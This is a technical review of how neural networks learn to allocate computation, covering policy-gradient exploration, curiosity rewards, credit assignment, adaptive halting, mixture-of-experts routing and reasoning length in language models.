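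With three or more options, the best one can fall behind a worse one even when training follows the exact average slope. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses a test problem with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent. Each option's parameter changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average, here about 0.15. The best option's rate is 0.01 × 0.85, or 0.0085, while the second-best option's is 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.038. The second-best option gains more than four times as fast because it started with more probability, and training takes over 7,000 iterations to escape it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the same rewards but starts the best option at 5 percent and the second-best at 1 percent,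 and the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations.

Sampling can trap the system permanently on a worse option. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes much larger steps after rare choices, and set the baseline at −1. Every reward then exceeded the baseline, so whichever option the system chose became more likely. At three learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs settled on the option worth 0, and the highest learning rate did worst. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this. With three options, though, even the baseline that minimises noise can lead to the wrong choice, while a higher, noisier one leads to the right choice. Besides reducing noise, a baseline evidently determines how quickly the system commits to an option.

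The ordinary policy gradient has better guarantees. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that it eventually converges on the best of a fixed set of options at any constant learning rate, though this may take a very long time. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a limit on the total reward lost during learning, but only if the learning rate is small relative to the gap between the best option and the next. Lattimore calls this requirement "disappointing". It is especially inconvenient for control outputs, because two computations are often almost equally useful.

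A working control output has shown similar behaviour. *Sampling Through the Lens of Sequential Decision Making* (2022) trained a policy to choose the examples from which an image-retrieval network learned. With one method of initialising the policy's weights, performance fell to its lowest point around the fifteenth pass through the data, with a pronounced dip on five of six measures. The paper attributes this to the same attraction towards a poor option. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the shape of the curves, not measured directly in the policy.

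Engineers usually watch for starvation by measuring the policy's entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one option dominates. In the two-forecaster example, entropy is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.06 at p = 0.99. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a language-model search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a language model with entropy near zero becomes resistant to further training. Low entropy is only a warning sign, because a policy that has correctly identified the best option also has low entropy.

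There are several ways to keep a policy exploring:

- **Start evenly.** If all K options begin with equal probability and training follows the exact slope, the best option's probability never falls below 1/K. This is little help if the options improve at different speeds and the best one changes.
- **Set a minimum.** Chung and colleagues prove that sampling every option often enough guarantees convergence, provided the updates correct for the extra sampling. If the system ran B on 5 percent of steps just to check on it, the checks would reduce the average reward by 0.015.
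- **Reward entropy.** In the example, a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy makes the policy settle at p = 0.95 instead of approaching 1. The system keeps collecting evidence about B, but it never fully adopts the best policy.
- **Change the update.** Mei and Osband reduce the weight of choices that did worse than average, especially rare ones. In theory this shortens the escape dramatically, but they also construct a counterexample in which the method stalls because several situations share the same parameters, as they do in any neural network. It still recovered faster than the ordinary method in a small image-classification test.

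Language-model engineers have adapted the last approach. Their training methods usually limit how far one update can raise a token's probability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Clip-Higher, a technique that relaxes this limit so that rare tokens that led to good results can gain more probability.

### What should the reward measure?

The designer has to choose what the reward measures, and this choice matters as much as the training method. Suppose that, of the four streams from the first section, only forecasts of stream D count toward the system's final score. The table gives invented average errors for each stream before and after the system reads and learns from it.

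| Stream | Error before | Error after | Fall in error | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed cycle, already learned) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (slow drift) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C (pure noise) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D (occasional jumps) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A reward for low error on the chosen stream would teach the system to read A, where it has nothing left to learn. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem, because an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise could sit in a dark room forever. Error is a good training signal for the forecasts, since a forecaster cannot change the data it has to match, but it is a bad signal when the same system also picks the data.

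A reward for high error would send the system to C. Curiosity researchers, who reward agents for exploring, call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television showing unpredictable images in a simulated maze, and agents with an error-seeking reward learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Some reached it consistently after enough training. The study also points out that even without real noise, ordinary events will be just as unpredictable to a model that is too simple or cannot observe some relevant fact.

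One proposed solution measures error only on features of the scene that the agent can affect, which should exclude the television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then produce the noise. A control output is always in this position because it can choose to read C. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) attributes the problem to using error to estimate how much information an observation will add.

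A reward for falling error avoids C and favours B. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed first a reward for raw error and then one for improvement. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the reward for improvement as the error on an observation before one training step minus the error after it. A single step gives a very noisy measurement of how much is left to learn, so they instead train a second network, the critic, to predict the lowest error the forecaster will ever reach on that kind of observation, and they reward the excess over this floor. If C's error is 4 and its floor is also 4, its reward is 4 − 4 = 0. The critic can become accurate well before the forecaster does, because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. In a small simulated grid containing both learnable and random events, this method produced a more accurate model in less time than rewards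 for raw error or for visiting unfamiliar places. The grid was deliberately simple, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) gives the most thorough comparison of rewards, using a test that closely resembles the four streams. A policy chose which of four predictors would receive data at each step. One target was constant, one drifted and two were pure noise, so the best policy would soon choose the predictor of the drifting target most of the time. Linke and colleagues tried 14 rewards with about 50,000 combinations of settings and ran each combination 200 times.

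Rewarding changes in error was fragile. The reward compared the average error in two windows of time, and only one of 12 choices of window length led to good behaviour. Part of the difficulty is that the target can drift. A predictor that keeps up with a moving target has a steady error, so it seems to make no progress, although its error would grow if it stopped learning.

A simpler reward, the amount by which the predictor's weight changed, worked better once each predictor could adjust its own learning rate, lowering it when successive errors pointed in opposite directions. The reward was useless with basic predictors, because they adjusted to every random fluctuation and so changed most on noise. With the adaptive predictors, the average error was 0.108 for this reward, 0.124 for change in error and 0.292 for squared error. Rewards based on normalised error and on changes in the variance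 of the predictions did almost as well, at 0.109 and 0.110. These results suggest that a designer should first make the predictors good at detecting when they have stopped learning, after which a simple reward may be enough.

None of these rewards would favour D, the only stream that affects the score. Falling error measures what the system can learn, and much of what it can learn has no use. Only a reward for the task itself, such as the improvement in the final score, would direct the system to D. This reward also fits the definition of the value of computation most closely. But it may arrive late or rarely, and then it gives little guidance at the start of training. Linke and colleagues began with curiosity rewards for this situation. A task reward also gives no credit for learning something that only a future task will need.

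### Credit over long delays

A system might store a fact at step 5, use it at step 90, and receive a reward at step 100. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier choices contributed to the reward. The basic policy gradient method multiplies the update for every choice by the reward that came afterwards, so a useful choice gets the same credit as 99 irrelevant ones. *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that good choices still get more credit on average, but the estimates are much noisier.

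Suppose that storing the fact raises the final reward by 0.3, and that each of the other 99 choices adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of their total is then about 10. It would take about 4,400 runs, half with the fact stored and half without, to bring the standard error of the estimated effect down to 0.3. With only one other choice instead of 99, about 44 runs would be enough. Discounting, which gives earlier choices less credit, reduces the noise but also removes most of the credit for storing the fact.

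A more effective approach is to train a critic that, unlike Bhaskara and Wang's, predicts the total future reward from the current situation. The system then judges a choice by how much the prediction changes. If the critic predicts 0.40 before the system stores the fact and 0.60 afterwards, and 0.05 is subtracted for the memory used, the choice immediately gets a credit of 0.15. The critic is itself a predictor, so it can learn by ordinary correction. Most practical systems close the gradient gap this way. The method depends on the critic's accuracy, because if its prediction does not reflect that the fact will matter, storing the fact earns no credit. Demski also worries about what happens when reward can influence the system's beliefs, including the beliefs that assign the credit.

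An older approach tried to do without a central critic. In the 1970s and 1980s, John Holland developed classifier systems, in which many small rules compete to act. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) describes his "bucket brigade" method. Each rule has a strength and bids part of it for the right to act. The winners' bids go to the rules that acted just before them, and whichever rule acts last collects the external reward. Suppose one rule retrieves a record and a second rule uses it to give a correct answer worth 1. If the second rule bid 0.6, it gains 0.4 overall and the first rule receives 0.6. Over many rounds, strength passes back along the chain to the rules that made success possible.

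*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) notes that Holland's scheme strongly resembles temporal-difference learning, the usual way to train a critic, in which each estimate moves towards the one that follows it. The resemblance depends on the size of the payments. *Economy of Minds* (2026) proves that the payments assign credit in much the same way as a critic if the next winner's payment equals, on average, the discounted future reward, but Holland's scheme does not guarantee that equality.

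The scheme also rewarded parasitic rules, which collect money without contributing. For example, a rule that retrieves a random record just before the answering rule acts will collect the same 0.6. A good critic would give it no credit, because the expected reward is the same before and after it acts. The bucket brigade pays a rule for its position in the chain without testing whether it contributed. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes another fault in Holland's system, where rules could create money and so cause inflation. Later designs conserved the total amount of money, and Eric Baum's Hayek machine closed further loopholes that let a rule profit without helping the system. According to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Baum recognised that a rule's best bid should equal the expected future reward from letting it act, and his system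 removed rules that ran out of money.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) revives the idea for groups of language-model agents. Each agent keeps a fraction of the reward that reaches it and passes the rest back to the agent before it. If the final reward is 1 and each agent passes back half, the last of three agents keeps 0.5, the second 0.25 and the first 0.125. In a chain of ten, the first agent would keep about 0.001. The fraction can differ between agents, so the decline need not be this steep, but the earliest agents in a long chain can still receive very little credit.

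### Training without reinforcement

Since reinforcement is noisy and slow, designers often try to train control outputs by backpropagation instead. The most direct way is a soft relaxation, which replaces the choice between forecasters with a blend. The system runs both forecasters and outputs p times A's forecast plus (1 − p) times B's. The blend changes smoothly with p, so backpropagation can adjust p without any random trials. But running both forecasters saves no computation during training, and the best blend may differ from the best choice.

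Suppose that A forecasts 4, B forecasts 8 and the true value is 5. The squared errors are 1 for A and 9 for B, so if both use the same amount of computation, the system should always run A. But the best blend gives A a weight of p = 0.75, because 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. If the finished system samples one forecaster with those probabilities, its average squared error is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, three times the error of A alone. Always picking the forecaster with the higher probability would fix this example. Even so, training on a blend generally doesn't prepare either forecaster to work by itself.

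A straight-through estimate uses a real choice to produce the forecast, then calculates the correction as if the choice had been a blend. The system therefore practises under the same conditions it will face in use, but the correction can be wrong. In the same example at p = 0.9, the system usually runs A and gets 4, which is too low. Blending in a little more of B would raise the forecast, so the correction lowers p. When the system runs B, the correction raises p by three times as much, but this happens only one time in ten. On average p falls towards 0.75, although running A every time would be best. In this case the calculation also needs B's forecast when only A was chosen, so training again saves no computation.

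The best-known relaxation for choosing when to stop is Adaptive Computation Time. After each step, the network produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and stops once the scores add up to nearly 1. With scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, it stops after three steps. The result is a weighted average of the three steps' outputs, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and a remainder of 0.3. The training loss includes a "ponder cost" equal to the number of steps plus the remainder, here 3.3, multiplied by a coefficient that sets the penalty on computation. Raising the second score to 0.5 lowers the remainder to 0.2 and the ponder cost to 3.2, so the scores can be trained by backpropagating the gradient of this cost.

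The slope leaves out the most important change, which is the drop in cost when the network stops a step earlier. As the second score approaches 0.7, the ponder cost falls smoothly towards 3.0. At 0.7 the network stops after two steps, the remainder becomes 0.7, and the cost drops abruptly to 2.7. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applied the method to images, notes that these jumps occur wherever the number of steps changes, and *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots one. *PonderNet* (2021) also criticises the method for its biased estimate of the slope and its sensitivity to the weight given to the ponder cost.

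PonderNet treats each halting score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped. Scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give a 30 percent chance of stopping after the first step, 28 percent after the second and 21 percent after the third, which leaves 21 percent for later steps. A training program can then weight the loss at each step by the chance of stopping there, and this average changes smoothly with the scores. Earlier methods sampled a stopping point instead, which made their updates noisy, so they needed large batches of data. Averaging avoids that noise but adds work in training, because the program has to evaluate late steps that the finished network will often skip.

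All of these methods require either a way to vary smoothly between the alternatives or a way to evaluate each one during training. Choosing between two forecasters, or whether to take a few extra steps, meets that condition. Choosing what to read or store usually doesn't, because the choice changes what the system encounters afterwards, and evaluating the alternative would mean running the rest of the task again. Reinforcement requires only the result of the choice the system made.

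## Does learned allocation beat fixed rules inside neural networks?

Learned allocation has beaten simple fixed rules in several kinds of neural network, but reinforcement has often not been the best way to learn it. When a network must choose where to look, reinforcement can find policies that nobody could have written down in advance. When it must choose which of its own parts to run, training with ordinary gradients has worked slightly better than reinforcement, and a fixed rule based only on the current word has done nearly as well as either. Most of the direct comparisons predate 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards.

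### Learning where to look

Mnih and colleagues' image classifier, which learns by reward where to move the small patch it sees, read handwritten digits about as well as a network that saw the whole image. It got 42.85 percent wrong with a single 8-by-8 patch in a random place. The error fell to 6.27 percent with two patches, 1.73 percent with four and 1.29 percent with six. A standard network that processed every pixel had an error of 1.35 percent. Six patches cover at most 384 of the 784 pixels, so the classifier needed less than half of the image.

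A harder test placed each digit at random in a 60-by-60-pixel image and scattered fragments of other digits around it. Each glimpse consisted of three square crops around the same point, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, with the larger two shrunk to 12 by 12, so the network saw the centre sharply and the surroundings blurred. The table compares this network, using eight glimpses, with a small convolutional network that had about the same number of weights. The largest images had twice as many fragments, and glimpses of them included a fourth, wider crop.

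| Image | Error with eight glimpses | Error of convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 60 by 60, no fragments | 1.84% | 2.31% |
| 60 by 60, four fragments | 5.23% | 7.83% |
| 100 by 100, eight fragments | 10.83% | 16.51% |

The glimpses reduced errors by about a fifth on clean images and by about a third on cluttered ones. This fits Mnih and colleagues' explanation that the network handles clutter by not looking at it. The glimpses saved little input on the 60-by-60 images, where eight glimpses contain 3,456 values, almost as many as the image's 3,600 pixels. On the larger images they contain 4,608 values against 10,000 pixels, and the gap would keep growing with image size.

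The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from learning where to look, because the convolutional network was very simple even for 2014 and no version of the classifier moved its patch along a fixed path with the same number of glimpses. A simple game called Catch gives better evidence that the learned policy was useful. A ball falls down a 24-by-24 screen, and the agent sees only a 6-by-6 area sharply. The agent is rewarded only for catching the ball, not for looking at it. After 20 million frames of training, the best agent caught the ball about 85 percent of the time and had learned to follow it with its gaze as it neared the bottom of the screen.

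However, Mnih and colleagues found it difficult to train a network to choose from a list of more than 25 locations. They had more success with a network that produced a pair of coordinates, with a fixed amount of random variation added during training. This is probably because a long list gives each location very few trials, whereas nearby coordinates give similar views, so one good look also provides evidence about the places around it.

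This difficulty helps explain why soft attention, which needs no random trials in training, displaced hard attention in most networks. Soft attention has to process every location, but the computation was manageable for a sentence or a moderately sized image. Hard attention remains useful where looking everywhere is impractical or impossible, as with a sensor that can only point in one direction at a time.

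### Steering a spotlight

A system that moves its attention also has to know where its attention is. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested how much giving an agent this information directly helps. Their agent also plays catch, on a 10-by-10 grid. The ball takes ten steps to fall and changes direction at an unpredictable point. Random noise covers the grid except for a 3-by-3 "spotlight", which the agent can move one square at a time. The agent gains half a point for each step the ball is inside the spotlight and loses half a point for each step it is outside. It also gains 2 points for catching the ball with its paddle and loses 2 for missing.

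A second grid shows the agent where the spotlight is. This grid is the agent's model of its own attention, or attention schema. The researchers provide the model, but the agent has to learn how to use it.

After 150,000 practice games, agents with the second grid scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, keeping the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 of the ten steps. They caught it about 70 percent of the time. Agents trained without the second grid scored only about 0.4 for tracking, or 5.4 steps. Switching off the grid after training also made performance much worse. In principle, an agent could do without the grid, because the spotlight appears as a clear patch in a noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one given more practice, might have learned to do so.

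They also tried something close to an "equal shares" rule. Because the spotlight removes four or five noisy pixels on average, they removed five from random places across the whole grid instead. The tracking score then peaked at about 0.5. The same amount of clear vision was evidently far more useful in one movable place than scattered across the grid. But if the agent had practised only with a working spotlight, part of the difference would come from the unfamiliar conditions.

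The result is less surprising given that the earlier network of Mnih and colleagues also received the coordinates of each glimpse along with its contents, so both systems had direct information about where they were looking. A control policy should therefore receive its own current settings as input. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent will discover for itself that tracking is useful, because it rewarded tracking directly. In Catch, the agent did discover this from the final reward alone.

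Later studies found smaller or more specific benefits. Liu and colleagues compared five ways of connecting attention to a controller, in games where several agents worked together to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. The attention schema design earned the highest rewards, but they describe its advantage as "marginal" and the results as preliminary. Of the variations they tried on that design, the two best were one that used the controller to switch off individual attention scores and one that passed the controller's prediction of attention to the part of the network that chose actions. The benefit may come partly from predicting attention and not only from controlling it.

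Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Improving How Agents Cooperate*, put the same kind of controller into an image classifier and trained it by ordinary gradients. The controller switches off some attention scores, so it produces a learned form of sparse attention. It made no significant difference to classification accuracy, but it helped when one network had to judge whether a record of another network's attention was genuine or scrambled. Accuracy on that task was 80.87 percent when both networks had an attention schema and 52.78 percent, barely better than guessing, when neither did. Most of the gain came from giving the observed network a schema, which made its attention easier to recognise.

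### How a router divides the work

Researchers first used reinforcement learning to choose which parts of a network to run. Emmanuel Bengio and others trained such choices by policy gradient in the mid-2010s, under the name conditional computation. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) note that Bengio's group already needed two extra terms in the training loss, one to make the parts specialise early and another to keep the choices diverse.

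In language models, the idea took the form of the mixture-of-experts layer. An ordinary transformer layer contains a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several versions of this block, the experts, each with its own weights. In the simplest design, a token passes through the layer in four steps:

1. The router, often a single matrix of weights, converts the token's current representation into a score for each expert.
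2. The layer converts the scores into probabilities, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. It runs the expert with the highest probability and skips the others.
4. It multiplies that expert's output by the probability, here 0.6, and passes the result on.

The network can therefore have many more weights without much more computation per token. Clark and colleagues estimate that a model that uses 110 million weights per token and has 32 experts to choose from predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 370 million weights.

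The multiplication in the last step makes the router trainable by backpropagation. Picking an expert is a discrete choice and has no gradient, but the multiplier varies smoothly. If a larger contribution from the chosen expert would have reduced the loss, the correction raises that expert's probability. The correction doesn't reflect whether the second expert would have done better, so strictly speaking it trains the strength of the chosen expert's contribution and not the choice. The method still works well in practice.

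A router trained by reinforcement treats the choice of expert as an action. In the version Clark and colleagues tested, the reward is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A second small network learns to predict this reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

The simplest router is a fixed rule called a hash, which permanently assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. One version divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder. With 64 experts, token 1,000 always goes to expert 40, whatever the sentence is about.

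### Load balancing

Without a mechanism to balance the load, learned routers often send most tokens to a few experts, and the others risk getting too few to learn from. In a large system the experts are also on different chips, so the chip holding a popular expert can run out of memory while the rest are idle.

To limit the memory needed, designers give each expert a maximum number of tokens. During training, Clark and colleagues set this maximum at twice the average share. If 1,024 tokens reach a layer with eight experts, the average share is 128 and each expert has room for 256. If the router sends 400 tokens to the same expert, the layer drops 144 of them at random. The dropped tokens skip the expert and continue to the next layer, which does little harm unless too many are dropped.

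Designers add a balancing term to the training loss to spread tokens more evenly among the experts. For each expert, the program multiplies the expert's share of the tokens by the average probability that the router gave it. The term is the sum of these products multiplied by the number of experts. If two experts each receive half of the tokens with an average probability of 0.5, the term is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If the first expert receives every token with an average probability of 0.9, the term is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8. Training can reduce the term by moving probability from overused experts to underused ones.

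Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, measured the effect of this fixed pressure on the Switch Transformer, which uses a gradient-trained router to send each token to one expert. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model without experts had a perplexity of 24.90 on text from the discussion site Reddit. Adding 64 experts and a learned router reduced it only to 24.80 without the balancing term, but to 23.65 with it. Over 90 percent of the improvement therefore depended on a rule that the designers had imposed on the router.

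Another approach adjusts the scores for a whole batch of tokens until every expert has about the same number. Clark and colleagues used one such method, Sinkhorn-BASE, as their main gradient-trained router. It took only 1 to 3 percent more time than the Switch design and was much less sensitive to the weight of the balancing term. But it made each token's expert depend on the other tokens in the batch, including later words in the same text. Training became unstable in larger models until the researchers shuffled the tokens between chips before balancing them. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the models had been using the assignments as clues to the words they were supposed to predict.

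### Reinforcement, gradients and a fixed hash

Clark and colleagues compared the three kinds of router most directly. They trained 168 language models, including some without experts, on 130 billion tokens each. The models used between 15 million and 1.3 billion weights per token and had up to 512 experts in every other layer. All three routers improved on models without experts. The gradient-trained router did best at every size, followed by the reinforcement-trained router and then the hash router. The table shows how much the loss fell each time the number of experts doubled, calculated from the slopes they fitted to their results.

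| Weights used per token | Gradient-trained | Reinforcement-trained | Fixed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 130 million | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 370 million | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The choice of router mattered less than having experts at all. The router trained by reinforcement nearly matched the gradient-trained one in the smallest models but was closer to the hash router in the largest. The ranking also varied between tasks. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, for example, adding experts helped the reinforcement-trained models most until they reached about 410 million weights.

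The difference is much larger when the fitted curves are extended to the point where experts would stop helping. That point is 937 billion weights per token with the gradient-trained router, 85 billion with reinforcement and 83 billion with the hash. These figures deserve little confidence, because even the smallest is more than 60 times the size of the largest model in the comparison. Clark and colleagues point out that changing one fitted number by 0.01 would lower the limit for reinforcement from 85 billion to 9 billion. They also trained one reinforcement-routed model with about 7 billion weights per token, and it still clearly outperformed an ordinary model of the same size.

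Exploration was a particular problem for reinforcement learning. When a router sends a token to an unsuitable expert, the token affects the expert's training as well as the router's, which can make the expert slightly worse at its usual work. The best expert for a token also keeps changing as the rest of the network learns. Sampling experts according to their probabilities, as the theory requires, substantially degraded the larger models. The most successful version added a learned baseline and a term that concentrated the router's choices, the opposite of the usual entropy bonus. The balancing term still pushed the router to use every expert.

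The two pressures had to be tuned together. In tests with 512 experts, the best reinforcement-trained models were comparable to the gradient-trained ones, but badly tuned ones did worse than the hash. The gradient-trained router worked well across a thousandfold range of weights for its balancing term. Anyone who can train a large model only once therefore has a strong reason to avoid reinforcement, even if its best result would be just as good.

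### Why a fixed hash can win

Roller and colleagues had judged the hash more favourably a year earlier. They compared it mainly with the Switch design, and the table gives the perplexities.

| Text and arrangement of experts | No experts | Switch | Fixed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one layer of 64 | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit, one layer of 128 | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit, five layers of 16 | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
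| General English text, one layer of 64 | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| Wikipedia, one layer of 16, vocabulary of 8,008 | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, one layer of 16, vocabulary of 267,739 | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

In a larger test with 4.5 billion total weights, the hash was also ahead of BASE, the gradient-trained design that Clark and colleagues later modified, throughout the 40,000 training steps. The hash completed about 11 percent more steps per second because it did not have to compute assignments.

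Because a hash never changes, each expert can specialise from the first training step, whereas a learned router keeps reassigning tokens while the experts are still learning to handle them. Roller and colleagues also suspect that learned routers group tokens badly. These routers tend to send similar words to the same expert, but similar words are the ones the model most needs to tell apart. Perplexity was 23.90 when the researchers grouped similar words together, 23.22 when they assigned words at random, and 23.17 when they separated similar words.

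The hash chooses an expert by the current word, the most relevant information available, so it is less arbitrary than it seems. Choosing by the previous word instead raised perplexity to 24.16, and choosing by position in the text gave 25.07, slightly worse than having no experts. The designer has in effect decided what the choice should depend on, which is the most important decision, and left only the details to chance.

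It is hard to estimate how much better a perfect router could be. When Roller and colleagues chose the expert using the true next word, perplexity fell to 1.97. But that choice reveals much of the answer, because with 64 experts and a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens, each expert would have to choose among only about 125 tokens. When they used another model's guess at the next word instead, perplexity was 25.02, so the experts provided no benefit.

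The number of layers with experts explains most of the conflict between the two studies. Roller and colleagues usually put experts in one layer, where Clark and colleagues also found that a hash did as well as a learned router. With experts in many layers, the learned router did better, but this advantage disappeared when Clark's team made the learned router repeat its first choice in every later layer. A word is the same in every layer, but its representation changes as the network takes account of the surrounding text, and only a learned router can respond to that change. The Switch design also beat the hash in the Reddit test with five layers. Roller's team found that using a different hash in each layer clearly helped, while Clark's team found no improvement.

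Ordinary gradient training works well for routing because the problem lacks most of the features that make reinforcement learning necessary. The loss on a token is available immediately after the model chooses experts, and that choice doesn't affect which text the model reads next.

### Depth and sparse attention

Recent methods for varying how many layers a token uses, such as *Dr.LLM*, Mixture-of-Depths and the looped language models of 2025, have also mostly been trained without reinforcement. Mixture-of-Depths fixes the number of tokens each layer processes, which, like the limit on tokens per expert, makes the amount of work predictable. The 2026 early-exit model was trained with reinforcement, but a designer could have achieved most of its saving by hand.

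In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, and here too designers have used simple grouping rules. Roller and colleagues cite the Reformer and the Routing Transformer, two designs for long texts that used hashing to find relevant earlier tokens quickly. Such a rule avoids computing most attention scores, unlike the learned masks of Liu and colleagues and Farrell and colleagues. A learned selection saves work only if the selector requires much less computation than the attention it replaces.

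### Choosing when to plan

A network that can simulate the results of its actions must choose how many simulations to run before it acts. Reinforcement suits this choice better than it suits routing, because a simulation's value can be measured only through the action that follows, perhaps several steps later. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement to train a controller to choose both the number of simulations and the predictive model for each. The controller learned to do more computation on harder problems, and its combined penalty for errors and computation was lower than that of policies that did a fixed amount.

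Kristopher Jensen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to human and animal behaviour in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. At each point in a maze, their agent could move or spend time imagining a sequence of moves. It learned to plan when planning improved its route enough to justify the delay, which helped explain differences in how long people paused to think.

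Both networks were tested on simulated tasks of modest size. Deep reinforcement learning did poorly in the tests by Callaway and colleagues, which is a reason not to assume that it will find a good planning policy elsewhere.

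## How do language models learn how long to think?

Hamrick's controller chose how many simulations to run before it acted. A language model that reasons in text makes a similar choice when it stops writing its chain of thought, the intermediate text before the answer, and gives its answer. Reinforcement learning changes when the model stops even if the reward does not depend on length. Researchers have also designed rewards that penalize longer reasoning, and small models trained this way have often kept most of their accuracy in mathematics while using about half the tokens.

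### Each token is both text and computation

A language model produces each token by running its input once through its layers. The token then joins the input, so the next pass can build on it. When a model writes "17 × 6 = 102" on the way to an answer, it records an intermediate result and gains several more passes through the network. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that support both benefits.

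Reasoning models end their thinking with a special marker and then write the answer. At every step the model gives this marker a probability, which controls how long it thinks. If the probability stayed at 1 in 5,000, the average chain of thought would be 5,000 tokens long, and doubling the probability would halve the length. In practice the probability varies with the text so far. A word such as "wait" also affects length, but less directly, because it usually introduces another round of checking. A model can skip thinking by producing the marker first.

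The control policy needs no extra outputs because the marker is one more entry in the model's vocabulary. But any training that changes the text can also change the allocation.

### Length changes even when nobody rewards it

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and on the response's format. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that samples several responses to each question, here 16. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and the average response grew steadily longer.

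DeepSeek attributes the growth in response length to the model's own adaptation. This is plausible for hard problems. If longer responses are right more often, GRPO makes them more likely, and without a penalty on compute, little limits their length. But the designers also influenced the result by limiting responses to 32,768 tokens at first and doubling the limit at step 8,200, when length and accuracy both jumped. Such a limit acts as a crude penalty on compute, because a response that reaches it before answering gets no reward for correctness.

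Some of the growth in response length may come from how the update is calculated. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in a response of 1,000 tokens but only −0.0001 in one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. The same division favours short responses among the correct ones, so whether responses get longer or shorter depends on how often the model succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor under GRPO, where correct and wrong responses roughly balance, and larger under GSPO, a variant that weights whole responses.

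*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates a similar effect in PPO, an older policy gradient method that uses a critic. The experiment used only four problems, which the model consistently failed, so every response earned a reward of −0.5. Responses still grew longer, although none scored higher than any other. Longer responses are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when a model answers the same question several times, its correct responses are usually shorter than its wrong ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in a small model during GRPO training. But cutting a response short would not necessarily make it correct, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

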